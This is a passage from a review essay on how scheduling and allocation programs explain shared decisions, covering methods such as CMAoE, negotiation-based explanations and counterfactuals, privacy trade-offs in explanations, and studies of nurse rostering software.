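A conversation doesn't necessarily fix this. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot doesn't know the person's model and proposes a plan and an explanation in rounds. The person can reject part of the explanation, point out a flaw in the plan or suggest a shorter one, and the exchange succeeds when the person accepts both. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), the system and the user exchange arguments, but the aim is still for the user to understand the system's decision. Someone who complains that a record is wrong needs an exchange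 that can change the record.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes an exchange of this kind. A conversation starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't expect. A language model reads what the person says and decides whether the robot or the person lacks a fact. If the robot lacks the fact, it updates its model and replans. If the person does, the robot supplies the fact and asks the person to repeat it.

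The paper describes an experiment about hosting a dinner party but reports no results. Both sides would start with facts that are true but incomplete, so the correct model would be everything either side knows. Disputes over assignments are harder. If the ward's record lists 12 nights for B and the true figure is 4, someone has to decide which to believe. B knows the true figure but has a reason not to mention it, and A, who would benefit from the correction, doesn't know it is needed.

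### Which goals cannot be met together

Comparing two plans also has the weakness that the second is only one of many that satisfy the foil, and the others may not share all its drawbacks. *Goal-conflict explanations* instead describe what is true of every possible plan. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) gives the example of two delivery trucks with too little fuel to meet all of a user's wishes. The user asks why the red truck doesn't avoid the road between a café and a packing station. The answer is that if it did, packages 0 and 2 could not travel in the same truck. This holds for every plan within the fuel limit.

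To give such answers, the program looks for *minimal unsolvable* sets of goals. No plan can meet all the goals in such a set, but if the user drops any one of them, some plan can meet the rest. On the ward, "A works no nights", "B works no nights" and "C works no nights" form such a set, because somebody has to work nights but any two of the wishes can be met together. This explains why one nurse must be disappointed, but not why it should be A. To explain that, the nurses would also need to compare what each would lose.

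The user's own request may also contain a conflict. In *RADAR-X* (2020), a user can propose several actions at once. If they can't all be part of one plan, the software shows either which ones clash or the largest combinations that would work.

Sometimes the user most needs to know what to give up. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. These two goals form the only minimal conflict. A *minimal correction* is a smallest set of goals to drop so that a plan can meet the rest. Here there are two, giving up dinner or giving up the match. When there are several conflicts, a correction has to remove at least one goal from each.

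Fouilhé and colleagues collected questions from future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company, including "Can this goal be met?", "How can it be met?" and "What happens if we insist on it?" These differ from the "why" questions asked by the people who watched the animations. Someone who is still deciding on a plan probably cares more about what it would take to change the current one than about why the program chose it.

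### Putting a language model in between

Most people can't write a question in a planner's formal language, so Fouilhé and colleagues use language models to translate, while conventional algorithms find the plans and the conflicts. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook dinner, a language model turns this into a formal question about the dinner goal. The algorithm returns the match as the goal to drop, and a language model words this result as "You'd need to cancel the sports match." Another language model suggests questions, because people in a pilot study had trouble thinking of any.

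The main study had 131 participants and compared this system with a simpler one, in which people chose questions from a fixed list and received answers from templates. Everyone had 15 minutes to plan a family's day from 19 possible activities, with 224 minimal conflicts among them. Each activity was worth one to three points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total. The software wasn't given the points, so it could explain conflicts but not recommend the best schedule.

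| | Language models (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The small difference in scores could easily be due to chance. The language-model group still gave its system significantly higher ratings for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. They may have liked needing fewer questions, since one question in ordinary language could lead to many formal ones. But a hospital that judged such a system only by its users' ratings would see an improvement even though the plans' scores showed no clear one.

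People who asked more questions tended to score higher in the language-model group, but not in the template group. This may mean that the conversations helped, or that more motivated participants both asked more and tried harder. Both groups received explanations, so the study can't measure how much explanations help compared with no explanation. Fouilhé and colleagues cite an earlier study in which goal-conflict explanations were more effective than no explanations.

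The researchers checked 100 of the questions and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. In most of the other cases, it asked for an unnecessary clarification or answered without consulting the algorithm when it should have. The translators ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer such errors. The researchers did not measure whether the answers accurately summarized the conflicts that the algorithm had found, and participants would have had difficulty noticing if a fluent answer left one out.

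They also switched off the part of the system that turns a new wish into a formal goal, so that everyone faced the same task. With it on, a parent could add a rule such as never taking the children shopping, and a nurse could in principle add a medical exemption that nobody had entered. This would supply a missing constraint but wouldn't correct a wrong record, because the starting facts and available actions stay fixed throughout the conversation.

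The best schedule in the study left out the parent's drink with friends, although the drink was worth three points, as much as any other activity. Each participant decided for the whole family, so nobody had to justify that loss to the parent.

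## How can an explanation show what other people would lose?

When a person asks "why not B?" about a shared plan, B would affect other people too. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a hospital scheduling program that solves the problem again with B imposed, for example that Howard must work the day shift on 8 February. But an optimizer that is free to change anything could return a roster that differs from the first in dozens of places. A reader comparing the two would struggle to tell which colleagues have to give something up for Howard and which changes are incidental.

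CMAoE, a method by Zehtabi and colleagues, keeps the alternative plan close to the original and then lists what each person would gain or lose.

### Why Tal's bed is not in storage

In one example, seven people share a storage room with 55 units of space. Each person gives a value to each of their belongings, and the program stores the combination with the highest total value. Tal values a bed at 4, more than anything else Tal owns, but it takes up 25 units and the best plan leaves it out. Tal can store only a computer and a fan, while Ziv can store five things.

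When Tal asks why the bed is missing, CMAoE adds a constraint that the bed must be in the room. It also adds a variable for each belonging, which equals 1 if the new plan treats that belonging differently from the old plan and 0 if it does not. The solver then maximizes

α × (total value of the new plan) − β × (number of changes from the old plan).

The answer lists the changes by person, with their values in brackets.

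| | Taken out | Put in | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tal | computer, fan (2) | bed (4) | +2 |
| Ziv | fridge, table (8) | | −8 |
| Gefen | chair (4) | | −4 |
| Aviv | clothes (2) | | −2 |
| Dagan | lamp (1) | | −1 |
| Everyone | 17 | 4 | −13 |

CMAoE can also give a short answer, that the total would fall, but the list is more useful to someone who wants to judge the trade-off. Ziv would bear more than half of the other people's loss. Dagan would lose the least, but the lamp is the only thing Dagan has in the room. Tal might find that worse than Ziv's loss of 8, and a plain sum of values can't reflect that the lamp is Dagan's only item. Zehtabi and colleagues describe another version of the problem whose objective also rewards the number of things stored for whoever has the fewest, so Dagan's lamp would count for more.

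The weights α and β determine which alternative Tal sees. If α is much larger than β, the solver looks for the most valuable plan that includes the bed and uses the number of changes only to break ties. This setting produced the table. If β is much larger, the solver looks for the plan with the fewest changes and uses value only to break ties. The answer is then shorter, but the alternative may be less valuable than the best plan that includes the bed.

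For Tal, the second setting would remove six things instead of seven. But to free 25 units with only six things, the solver would have to remove a chair that belongs to Noam, and the example's figures imply that the total would fall by at least 14. Noam would then appear among the losers, although a better plan with the bed removes none of Noam's things.

Zehtabi and colleagues compared the settings on 400 questions about four kinds of problem: shared storage, dividing tasks, seating wedding guests and routing vehicles. The alternatives had the same quality and the same number of changes for 145 questions. Both measures were within 30% of each other for 189 questions, including those 145. At least one measure differed by more than 30% for the other 211, which is more than half of the questions, although the researchers conclude that the settings usually make no big difference. They used the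 first setting for their user studies because its alternatives were slightly better.

Even with fixed weights, several alternatives may be equally good, and the solver returns only one. If the bed could displace either Gefen's things or Aviv's with equally good results, an arbitrary choice would determine whether Gefen or Aviv seems to be blocking Tal. Zehtabi and colleagues would like a later version to offer several alternatives.

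### How students reacted to the list

In the first user study, 207 computer science students each imagined being someone like Tal in two or three of the four problems. The researchers deliberately gave them very unfavourable outcomes. The students rated their satisfaction with the outcome and their wish to complain, each from 1 to 5. They then received one of three answers and rated both again. The answers were "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated", the short statement about the total, and the full list.

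Each cell gives average satisfaction, then the average wish to complain.

| | Storage | Dividing tasks | Wedding seating | Vehicle routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 1.52 / 4.32 | 1.79 / 3.82 | 1.14 / 4.42 | 2.14 / 3.89 |
| "Sorry" | 1.58 / 4.11 | 1.63 / 4.00 | 1.40 / 4.15 | 2.04 / 3.64 |
| Total only | 2.20 / 3.79 | 2.70 / 2.67 | 2.18 / 3.77 | 2.63 / 3.29 |
| Full list | 2.77 / 2.97 | 2.59 / 2.89 | 2.54 / 3.42 | 2.92 / 2.85 |

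The full list helped in every problem, but average satisfaction never reached 3, the middle of the scale. That is reasonable, since the explanation did not change the outcome. When students divided tasks, the total alone did about as well as the list, and the differences between the three answers fell just short of statistical significance. Students also rated the explanations themselves, and they liked the list significantly better than the total for weddings and vehicles. Zehtabi and colleagues suspect the other two problems were too simple for the details to matter much.

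The "sorry" group shows that getting a reply isn't enough by itself. But the study doesn't show whether the figures have to be true, because nobody received a list with invented losses. Every outcome in the study was also optimal, so the drop in complaints can't show whether people's satisfaction depends on the outcome being correct.

### Would the others agree to the alternative?

Tal may still want the bed even after accepting that the group would lose 13. In *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?*, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) appeal to the person's own interest instead. Their program's explanation is that colleagues would refuse the alternative, and that further bargaining would leave the person no better off than the original plan.

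Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide a report and a clean-up between them. The report would take Ana 2 units of effort and Ben 5. The clean-up would take Ana 6 and Ben 3. The program proposes that Ana write the report and Ben clean up, the split that takes the least total effort.

To check that Ana and Ben would both accept a division of the jobs, the program simulates a negotiation. If someone rejects an offer, the next person in turn offers the division that suits them best among those not yet offered. Ana would propose that Ben do both jobs, then Ben would propose that Ana do both, and then only one division would be left. The program works out what each would accept by *backward induction*, reasoning from the last offer back to the first.

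1. In the last division, Ana cleans up at a cost of 6 and Ben writes the report at a cost of 5. Nothing else is left, so both have to take it.
2. One step earlier, Ben offers that Ana do both jobs, at a cost of 8. Ana can get 6 by waiting, so Ana refuses.
3. Before that, Ana offers that Ben do both, at a cost of 8. Ben can get 5 by waiting, so Ben refuses.
4. The program's first offer costs Ana 2 and Ben 3. Both would do worse by refusing, so both accept.

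Suppose Ana thinks Ben finds both jobs easy, and asks why he doesn't do both. The program shows her how the negotiation would go if it started from that assignment. Ben refuses, Ana refuses Ben's reply, and Ana ends up with the clean-up at a cost of 6 instead of 2.

This threat is somewhat artificial. Zahedi and colleagues leave the original plan out of the branch they display, so the bargaining can't return to it. In an office, Ana and Ben could go back to the first offer, and Ana would have lost nothing by asking. The branch still gives Ana a reason to think Ben would not agree.

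Zahedi and colleagues also assume that the program has everyone's true costs, as well as the cost of each plan to the team's overall performance. Under that assumption, they prove that the program can refute every foil a person might raise. They describe the branch as a certificate of fairness, but like the comparison on the ward, it is only as reliable as the stored costs. In a footnote, they suggest that an explanation could also start a conversation in which people supply preferences the program lacks, but they leave this for future work.

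In a test of the explanations, 38 students imagined sharing the cooking in a restaurant or the work on a class project. Most chose the program's division as fair when they saw it next to two or three alternatives. Those who preferred an alternative rated three explanations from 1 to 5. One merely stated that the others would not accept the alternative and that it would not ensure good performance. Another listed the teammate's costs and the team's performance for every possible division. The third showed the branch of the negotiation.

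| | Cooking: understandable | Cooking: convincing | Project: understandable | Project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| All costs | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Negotiation | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

With three cooking tasks to divide, people found the full set of costs as convincing as the negotiation. With five project tasks, they had more divisions to read about and found the negotiation more convincing, though harder to follow. These averages come from a minority of a small group. In a second study, 40 graduate students imagined writing a paper together, and those who disputed the division saw only the negotiation. They found it understandable but only moderately convincing.

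Simulations suggested that people who underestimate how much tasks burden their colleagues are likely to ask for an explanation, because they tend to think they have found a better plan. They also need longer explanations. People who overestimate that burden expect their colleagues to refuse a change, so they don't ask. Someone with a mistaken assignment may therefore stay silent out of consideration for colleagues who would hardly mind a change.

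A plan that meets a program's definition of fairness may also seem unfair to the people in it. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025), six people decorated virtual cookies with a partner while a simulated robot assigned the tasks. One version of the robot tried to even out how well each partner's tasks matched their skills and preferences. The researchers' formula predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7, but participants rated this version 3.33. The most skilled participants wanted more of the work they were best at, and the formula gave them less. Six people are too few for firm conclusions, but the gap is a reason to ask the people affected before calling an allocation fair.

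### What would have had to be different?

CMAoE and the simulated negotiation are both ways to defend the original plan, while a counterfactual explanation identifies which inputs would have had to differ for the person to get what they wanted. Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR*, give the example of a patient with an urgency score of 3 who has to wait three months for an appointment. The patient is told that with a score of 5, the appointment would have been next month. The GDPR is the European Union's data protection law, and lawyers disagree about how far it entitles people to explanations of automated decisions.

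Raising the value of Tal's bed raises the total of every plan that includes the bed by the same amount and changes no other plan. The best plan with the bed is 13 behind the best plan overall, so the two tie when the bed's value rises by 13, from 4 to 17. Korikov and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the objective is a sum of values for yes-or-no choices and those values don't appear in the constraints. A single re-solve therefore gives the 13 used in both kinds of explanation, as the group's loss in CMAoE and as the amount by which Tal's bed fell short in the counterfactual.

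Appointments take more work, because a patient has an appointment in both plans and a higher urgency score changes how each one rates. Korikov and colleagues narrow down the required score by halving its possible range and re-solving the problem each time.

*Counterfactual Explanations via Inverse Constraint Programming* (Korikov and Beck, 2021) extends the approach to requests that involve several decisions. In its example, a manufacturer asks why one order won't arrive in two days and another in five. The answer is that both would arrive on time if the first were given higher priority for an extra $50 and the second for an extra $30.

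To compute this, the software first finds the best plan that meets both dates. It then looks for the smallest change in the two priorities that makes this plan at least as good as every alternative found so far, and solves the delivery problem with the changed priorities. If the solution is better than the original plan, the software adds it to the alternatives and adjusts the priorities again, until no alternative is better. Working back from a plan to the inputs that would make it optimal is called *inverse optimization*.

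The manufacturer can act on the answer by paying more, but Tal can't act on it because ratings in the storage study ran only from 1 to 5, so no rating, honest or not, could have reached 17. When the scale leaves room, as it did for nurse A, who could have claimed a higher burden for nights, people can learn from a counterfactual how far they would have to exaggerate.

Korikov and colleagues set aside cases in which the foil is exactly as good as the chosen plan, because the only explanation would be that the solver broke a tie arbitrarily, which they consider unsatisfying. But someone with an odd assignment would welcome this explanation, since it means the group could grant their request without making the objective worse.

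These methods change only figures in the objective. The room's size is in a constraint, so they could not show that the bed would have fitted into a larger room. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) extends the approach to figures in the constraints. Learning that the bed would have fitted into a larger room could lead Tal to question the room's size instead of competing with Ziv for space.

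In their second user study, Zehtabi and colleagues gave 40 computer science students and graduates either CMAoE's full list or a counterfactual from Korikov and Beck's method. In the storage problem, the wish to complain fell from 4.42 to 3.05 with the list and to 3.81 with the counterfactual, a significant difference. Satisfaction rose from 1.37 to 2.68 with the list and to 2.19 with the counterfactual. The two explanations had almost the same effect in the wedding problem, where the wish to complain fell from 3.27 to about 2.6 and satisfaction did not rise.

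Zehtabi and colleagues' statistical analysis found no significant difference in satisfaction between their explanations and counterfactuals in either problem, so it doesn't support their conclusion that their explanations improve satisfaction more. The storage participants did rate the list higher than the counterfactual on seven qualities, including whether it gave them the information they needed to decide whether to complain (3.58 versus 2.48). They even found the list more useful for acting on, although helping people to act is supposed to be the strength of counterfactuals.

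The study also covered only two of the four problems. Korikov and Beck's method could not handle the division of tasks, and for vehicle routing it would have suggested changing the distances on the map.

### Whose information is it?

CMAoE's list shows Tal in detail what Ziv, Gefen, Aviv and Dagan care about. Revealing a preference about fridges does little harm, but a nurse's burden score may reflect an illness or a family problem. Kraus and colleagues count both disclosing other people's preferences and concealing information among the ethical problems of explaining group decisions.

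Korikov and colleagues change only the questioner's own figures, partly to protect everyone else's privacy. This keeps individual figures out of the explanation, but Tal can still subtract 4 from 17 to find the group's loss of 13. In a small group, a total can reveal an individual's figure. If nurse A learns only that the ward's total would rise by 6, A can add their own gain of 4 and work out that the others would lose 10. If B is the only other nurse whose shifts would change, A knows that B would lose all 10.

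In *A Logic-Based Framework for Explainable Agent Scheduling Problems*, Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh try to limit such disclosures. They define the privacy loss of an explanation as the number of constraints in it that the questioner has no right to see, and their program searches for the explanation with the smallest loss.

In one example, an employee, Thanos, wants only morning or afternoon shifts and asks why the schedule ignores this. One answer is that only one person can work on Tuesday morning and Rose's wish for that shift took priority. Another is that only one person can work on Tuesday afternoon and Vicky's wish took priority. If Thanos may see Rose's wishes but not Vicky's, the first answer has a privacy loss of 0 and the second a loss of 1, so the program gives the first.

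This kind of count treats all private facts alike, so a preference for early starts and a medical restriction each add 1. The answer also doesn't explain why Rose's wish took priority. In the example, the weights depend on seniority, which may be what Thanos would want to dispute.

Vasileiou and colleagues asked 60 people to imagine that a schedule had ignored their wishes and to choose between two explanations: one that gave a colleague's name and private constraint as the reason, and one that gave only a scheduling rule everyone knew. Most (83.4%) chose the rule, and many of them called it more informative and more equitable. When asked what explanations should contain in general, 88% wanted only public information. However, only 54% of those who chose the rule were satisfied with it.

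A rule alone may not explain the decision. If Thanos isn't allowed to see Rose's wishes either, Vasileiou and colleagues suggest removing them and keeping the general rule that no two people can work the same shift on the same day. But that rule would equally allow Thanos to work on Tuesday morning and Rose to work another shift. By the researchers' own definition, an explanation's constraints must imply the decision, and this rule doesn't. The rule is accurate, but Thanos can't use it to tell whether the decision was a legitimate trade-off or a mistake.

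*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reveals some private costs, but no more than the argument needs. It starts with the alternative's largest cost and adds more until their total is at least the cost of the original. Suppose the assigned meeting time has a cost of 2, and the time someone asks for would add a cost of 3 involving one colleague and a cost of 2 involving another. The 3 alone exceeds the cost of the assigned time, so the explanation can leave out the second colleague.

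In a study with 130 people, 64% found an explanation that cited two people's preferences easier to understand than one that cited three, and 81% found it easier than one that cited four. This is compatible with the students' liking for CMAoE's list, since most of them compared named losses with a bare total or an apology, not a short list with a long one.

The shorter explanation has two drawbacks. It exposes the people with the most to lose, because the program starts with the largest figures. It can also make a request look more harmful to others than it is, because the program keeps every other assignment fixed instead of solving again. Moving one more meeting might satisfy everyone, but the explanation would not show that option.

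An explanation can also leave out names. *Explaining Preference-Driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and Zehtabi, 2022) presents a program that finds why a schedule denied someone's wish and turns the reasons into readable text that protects other people's privacy. Employees at the bank J.P. Morgan preferred its explanations to human-written ones. According to Vasileiou and colleagues, the program protects privacy by deleting references to individuals. Deleting these references would hide very little in a team of three.

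A published schedule can disclose private facts even without an explanation. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Senderovich and colleagues show how an attacker can start from a schedule and search for the hidden data that would have produced it. This is an inverse problem much like the one Korikov and Beck solve to generate explanations. Each explanation makes the attacker's task easier by adding a fact. CMAoE lets people keep asking questions until they are satisfied, so with enough questions Tal could learn roughly how much everyone values their belongings.

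Secrecy harms B as well as A. When the ward tells A that B would lose 10 points if A moved to days, B is the person best placed to know whether that is true. The ward could show B the figure before explaining the assignment to A, and ask whether it is still right and whether A may see it. B might have a reason not to correct an outdated score of 12, but B would know that the ward was using it to keep a colleague on nights.

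## How do nurses judge rosters made by an algorithm?

The ward of three nurses needed only one burden score for each nurse and shift. Real rosters have to satisfy many rules at once, and nurses may judge them by standards that nobody wrote into the program. *Using data science to optimise nurses’ shift patterns in acute hospitals* (Emmanuel, 2025) distinguishes *hard constraints*, which no roster may break, from *soft constraints*, which a roster should respect if it can, such as a nurse's request for a day off. Breaking a soft constraint makes the roster's score worse. The rules on the ward of three nurses were hard constraints.

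Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, describe a system that a 671-bed hospital in Taiwan introduced in 2023. Every shift must have enough nurses, including enough with the right qualifications. Nobody may work two shifts in one day, six days in a row, or a day shift straight after a night shift. Among the rosters that obey these rules, the program looks for the one with the lowest weighted sum of five scores, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Four nurse managers and two specialists in health informatics agreed on the weights:

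- 0.30 for uneven workloads
- 0.25 for unmet wishes
- 0.20 for a poor mix of junior and senior staff
- 0.15 for breaches of labour rules
- 0.10 for having too many or too few staff on a shift

Suppose that granting one more request would lower the score for unmet wishes by 0.020 but raise the score for uneven workloads by 0.015. With the hospital's weights, the gain is 0.25 × 0.020 = 0.0050 and the loss is 0.30 × 0.015 = 0.0045, so the program grants the request. If the managers had set the weight on uneven workloads at 0.40 and shrunk the others in proportion, the weight on unmet wishes would be about 0.21. The gain would then be 0.0043 and the loss 0.0060, so the program would refuse the request even though the nurse's situation was the same.

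Shia and colleagues tested several sets of weights on six months of rosters. They measured how uneven the nurses' workloads were by dividing the standard deviation by the average.

| Weights | Unevenness | Wishes granted |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on even workloads | 0.07 | 79.3% |
| The hospital's choice | 0.09 | 84.6% |
| More weight on wishes | 0.12 | 89.1% |

The choice of weights therefore affects about one wish in ten, and a nurse whose wish is affected needs to know who chose the weights and why.

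A rule can also be incomplete. The hospital intends the ban on a day shift after a night shift to guarantee at least 11 hours of rest. But the published formula allows a day shift after an evening shift, which leaves only eight hours of rest if each shift lasts eight hours. Studies in Emmanuel's review link breaks of under 11 hours to fatigue, poor sleep and sickness absence. A nurse who complained about such a pair of shifts could be told, accurately, that the roster broke none of the program's rules.

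### Equality in principle, need in a dispute

For *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues interviewed three nurses at a retirement home. All three favoured equal treatment when they talked about fair rosters in general. One said that staff get really upset if one person has a single weekend off and another has three. But the same nurse thought that a doctor's appointment should take priority over a trip to the hairdresser. She also complained about a colleague who worked only mornings because of her children, but on reflection decided this was fair.

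The researchers then surveyed 51 health workers, nearly all in Germany. When asked to describe fair scheduling in their own words, 36 mentioned equality and 22 mentioned need, including 11 who mentioned both. Nobody mentioned rewards for past effort, which the researchers call equity.

Each participant also read 18 short descriptions of disputes in which they and a colleague wanted the same day off. Each side had an argument based on need (a doctor's appointment or a friend's wedding), equality (few wishes granted or few weekends off recently) or equity (covering for sick colleagues or working exhausting shifts). Participants rated the fairness of each decision from 1 to 7.

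| Argument | Average rating when it won | Average rating when it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 5.06 | 4.07 |
| Equality | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| Equity | 4.11 | 4.99 |

The differences between the three arguments were modest but all statistically significant. People who name equality as their principle still tend to think the person with the greater need should get the day off.

According to Uhde and colleagues, most scheduling algorithms are implicitly based on equality. Suppose nurses B and C both want Friday off. B has a hospital appointment and C wants to go to a concert, but C has had two fewer wishes granted this year. A program that equalizes granted wishes will give C the day, and its explanation, that C was behind on wishes, will be true. If the nurses on this ward think like those in the survey, though, this roster violates what they expect in such a dispute. The fault is then in the program's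 objective, since the data are correct and the solver has found the optimum.

Adding need to the objective is hard because the program would have to know why each nurse wants each day off and how much it matters. Uhde and colleagues point out that looking after a child may seem more important than a concert, but less so if the child's other parent is at home, or if the concert is a date that could lead to a family. The nurses they interviewed wanted to know why a request had failed, but didn't want to tell everyone the reasons for their own requests. A rule based on need can also work against people without children. One nurse said she had felt like a robot when, as an apprentice, she was told she could easily work 12 or 13 days in a row because she had no other obligations.

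Someone also has to define equality by deciding whether to count all granted wishes or only the disputed ones, how far back to count, and how to compare part-time with full-time staff.

Uhde and colleagues therefore suggest that software should keep weekends and granted wishes roughly equal among nurses, spot conflicts early, and show which legally allowed changes would resolve them. The nurses involved would then settle each conflict between themselves, and toss a coin if they couldn't agree.

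Participants rated joint decisions as fairer than the system's decisions (4.84 compared with 4.33), but this is weak evidence for the proposal. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (two-sided p ≈ 0.075). The descriptions also simply stated that the two colleagues had decided together, and one participant commented that such a decision is logically fair because it rests on mutual agreement. On a real ward, the more senior or more stubborn nurse might get their way.

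Letting nurses choose their own shifts can also fail the group. Emmanuel describes an earlier trial of this in which nurses felt they had more control over their time and could give patients better care. But the scheme collapsed because staff broke the rostering rules and put their own preferences before the ward's needs.

### When a program refuses a holiday

In *What to expect from opening up ‘black boxes’?*, Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021) asked 209 health professionals to imagine that their holiday request had been refused. Participants read that either a person or an automated system had made the decision. They received no explanation, an explanation based on equality, or one based on equity.

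The researchers measured *informational justice*, or how well people feel others have kept them informed and given them reasons. Leaving out an explanation lowered this rating only when a human made the decision. Perhaps people expect reasons from a manager but not from a program. If so, the ratings might not drop when a hospital replaces a manager who explains decisions with a program that doesn't, even though nurses would no longer get explanations.

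Each combination of decision-maker and explanation had only about 35 participants, so the study could have missed a small effect of explaining the automated decision. It also included no explanation based on need, the argument health workers had found most persuasive in the earlier survey. Participants thought the human treated them with more respect and gave them more say, and that the automated system was more consistent.

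In the second part of the study, participants acted as the decision-maker and could delegate the decision to an automated system. Those who delegated an unpleasant decision often placed the responsibility elsewhere, and they responded differently when the person affected asked for reasons. Jobson's *Explaining the Responses of Front Line Managers* quotes a ward manager who did something similar. The manager would show staff the rostering screen and tell them, "The system doesn't allow it. Blame the system."

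For *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues (2025) held four focus groups with 21 nurses, supervisors and temporary staff in Switzerland. Participants hoped that a program could act as a neutral arbiter and make scheduling less emotional. They wanted it to produce a draft that people could adjust, and to take account of recent unfairness and of duties often left out of rosters, such as mentoring.

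Eighteen of the 21 participants stressed fairness and participation. Thirteen thought AI could make scheduling fairer or more efficient, and eight worried about its reliability or the loss of human oversight. The participants had volunteered and could hear one another's answers, so these counts are poor estimates of how common each view is among nurses. Renggli and colleagues also applied an optimization model to a hospital unit with 35 staff. This pilot showed how to set up the mathematics, but the researchers left the effect on nurses' satisfaction to future work.

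### Before and after in a Taiwanese hospital

The Taiwanese study did measure what nurses thought of the rosters they worked. It covered 156 nurses in eight departments. Managers made the rosters by hand from January to June 2023, and the software made them from July to December.

| | By hand | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Perceived fairness, out of 5 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
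| Transparency and explanations, out of 5 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Wishes granted | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Broken rules per roster | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Hours spent on scheduling each month | 32 | 6 |

These are large improvements, but the study had no control group. Nurses had more of their wishes granted and worked rosters that broke fewer rules. They also received an hour of training, and the hospital set up a committee to review the fairness figures every month. Any of these changes could have made nurses more satisfied, even without the explanations. Shia and colleagues acknowledge that other changes at the hospital may have contributed, and they call for randomized trials that compare systems with and without explanations.

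The researchers counted 82 nurses (52.6%) as regular users, who looked at the explanations at least once per roster. Nurses who looked more often tended to be more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.456, so use and satisfaction share about 21% of their variation. This doesn't show which caused which, and the researchers note that satisfied nurses may be more inclined to look. Nurses who were getting their preferred shifts might also have found the system more pleasant to use.

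Shia and colleagues go further and argue that nurses would have been unlikely to keep using the system without explanations. By the third month, 148 nurses had adopted it, at least 66 of them without looking at the explanations regularly. In a survey, 122 nurses said the explanations helped them understand their shifts, but at least 40 of these nurses looked at the explanations less than once per roster. The researchers recorded how often nurses opened the explanations but did not test whether the nurses understood them.

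### An explanation of workload

Before the optimizer builds a roster, a separate machine-learning model predicts each nurse's capacity for work from 18 inputs, including fatigue, experience and recent overtime. The explanations cover only this prediction, so even a nurse who understood them perfectly would not learn why a colleague got the shift they wanted. The explanations use a method called SHAP, which gives each input a positive or negative contribution. These contributions add up to the difference between the nurse's prediction and the average prediction.

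Suppose the average capacity score is 60 and nurse A's is 48. The explanation might show −9 for fatigue, −5 for overtime and +2 for experience, which add up to −12. This could help A spot a mistake in the overtime record. But the roster also depends on how many nurses each shift needs and what other nurses have requested. If B withdrew a request for Friday off, A might get that day off instead, but A's explanation would stay the same because A's data hadn't changed.

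To protect privacy, the hospital limited each explanation to the nurse's own data, so the explanation couldn't list what colleagues would lose, which CMAoE does for Tal's bed. The roster also wasn't re-solved to see what would happen if A got the day off. A nurse could not use the explanation to check the weights or find a missing rule.

Managers used the explanations to answer complaints. One said that complaints about unfair schedules had fallen, and added, "When someone questions an assignment, I can show them the SHAP explanation." Complaints may have fallen because the rosters were better, or because nurses found it hard to dispute a chart about fatigue. Of the 24 nurses interviewed, 11 described some remaining tension over preferences the system had overridden.

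### Counts that don't add up

Shia and colleagues also report that the software stopped novices from getting an unfair share of night shifts. Novices made up 26.9% of the nurses but worked 42.1% of the night shifts under the handmade rosters, compared with 27.4% under the software. If these figures are right, the nurses had good reason to be more satisfied, and the old rosters were a poor standard for judging fairness.

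However, the counts behind the percentages are hard to believe. Each cell gives the number of shifts or events assigned to novices, followed by the total for all nurses.

| | By hand | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Night shifts | 69 of 164 | 49 of 179 |
| Weekend shifts | 69 of 179 | 49 of 175 |
| Overtime shifts | 69 of 186 | 49 of 179 |
| Consecutive night shifts | 69 of 190 | 49 of 180 |

Novices are very unlikely to have had exactly 69 of each of the four before the change and exactly 49 of each after it. The totals are also far too low. If each of the eight departments had just one nurse on duty every night, the first six months would include 1,448 night shifts, not 164. There are also more consecutive night shifts than night shifts, which seems impossible. The article's discussion refers to "69 out of 156 novice nurses", although the hospital had only 42 novices.

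The counts may come from a small sample or measure something other than shifts, but the article describes them as all such events in each category. The data are not public, but other researchers can request them. Until someone checks the data, these figures are not good evidence that the software removed the bias.

According to the article, every roster the program generates obeys all the hard constraints, yet there were 1.3 broken rules per roster after the software was introduced. This may be because people changed the rosters after the program generated them.

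### Why managers edit the roster

Ward managers often edit automatic rosters by hand. Jobson studied a mental health trust in Britain's National Health Service that had introduced rostering software that could schedule shifts automatically. None of the 15 ward managers he interviewed found its automatic rosters acceptable as they stood. In August 2010, the software set between 0% and 60.7% of permanent staff's hours on their wards, with a median of 42.6%, and the managers filled in the rest themselves. Ten of the 15 described the software as easy to use, so difficulty using it can't be the main reason for the hand editing.

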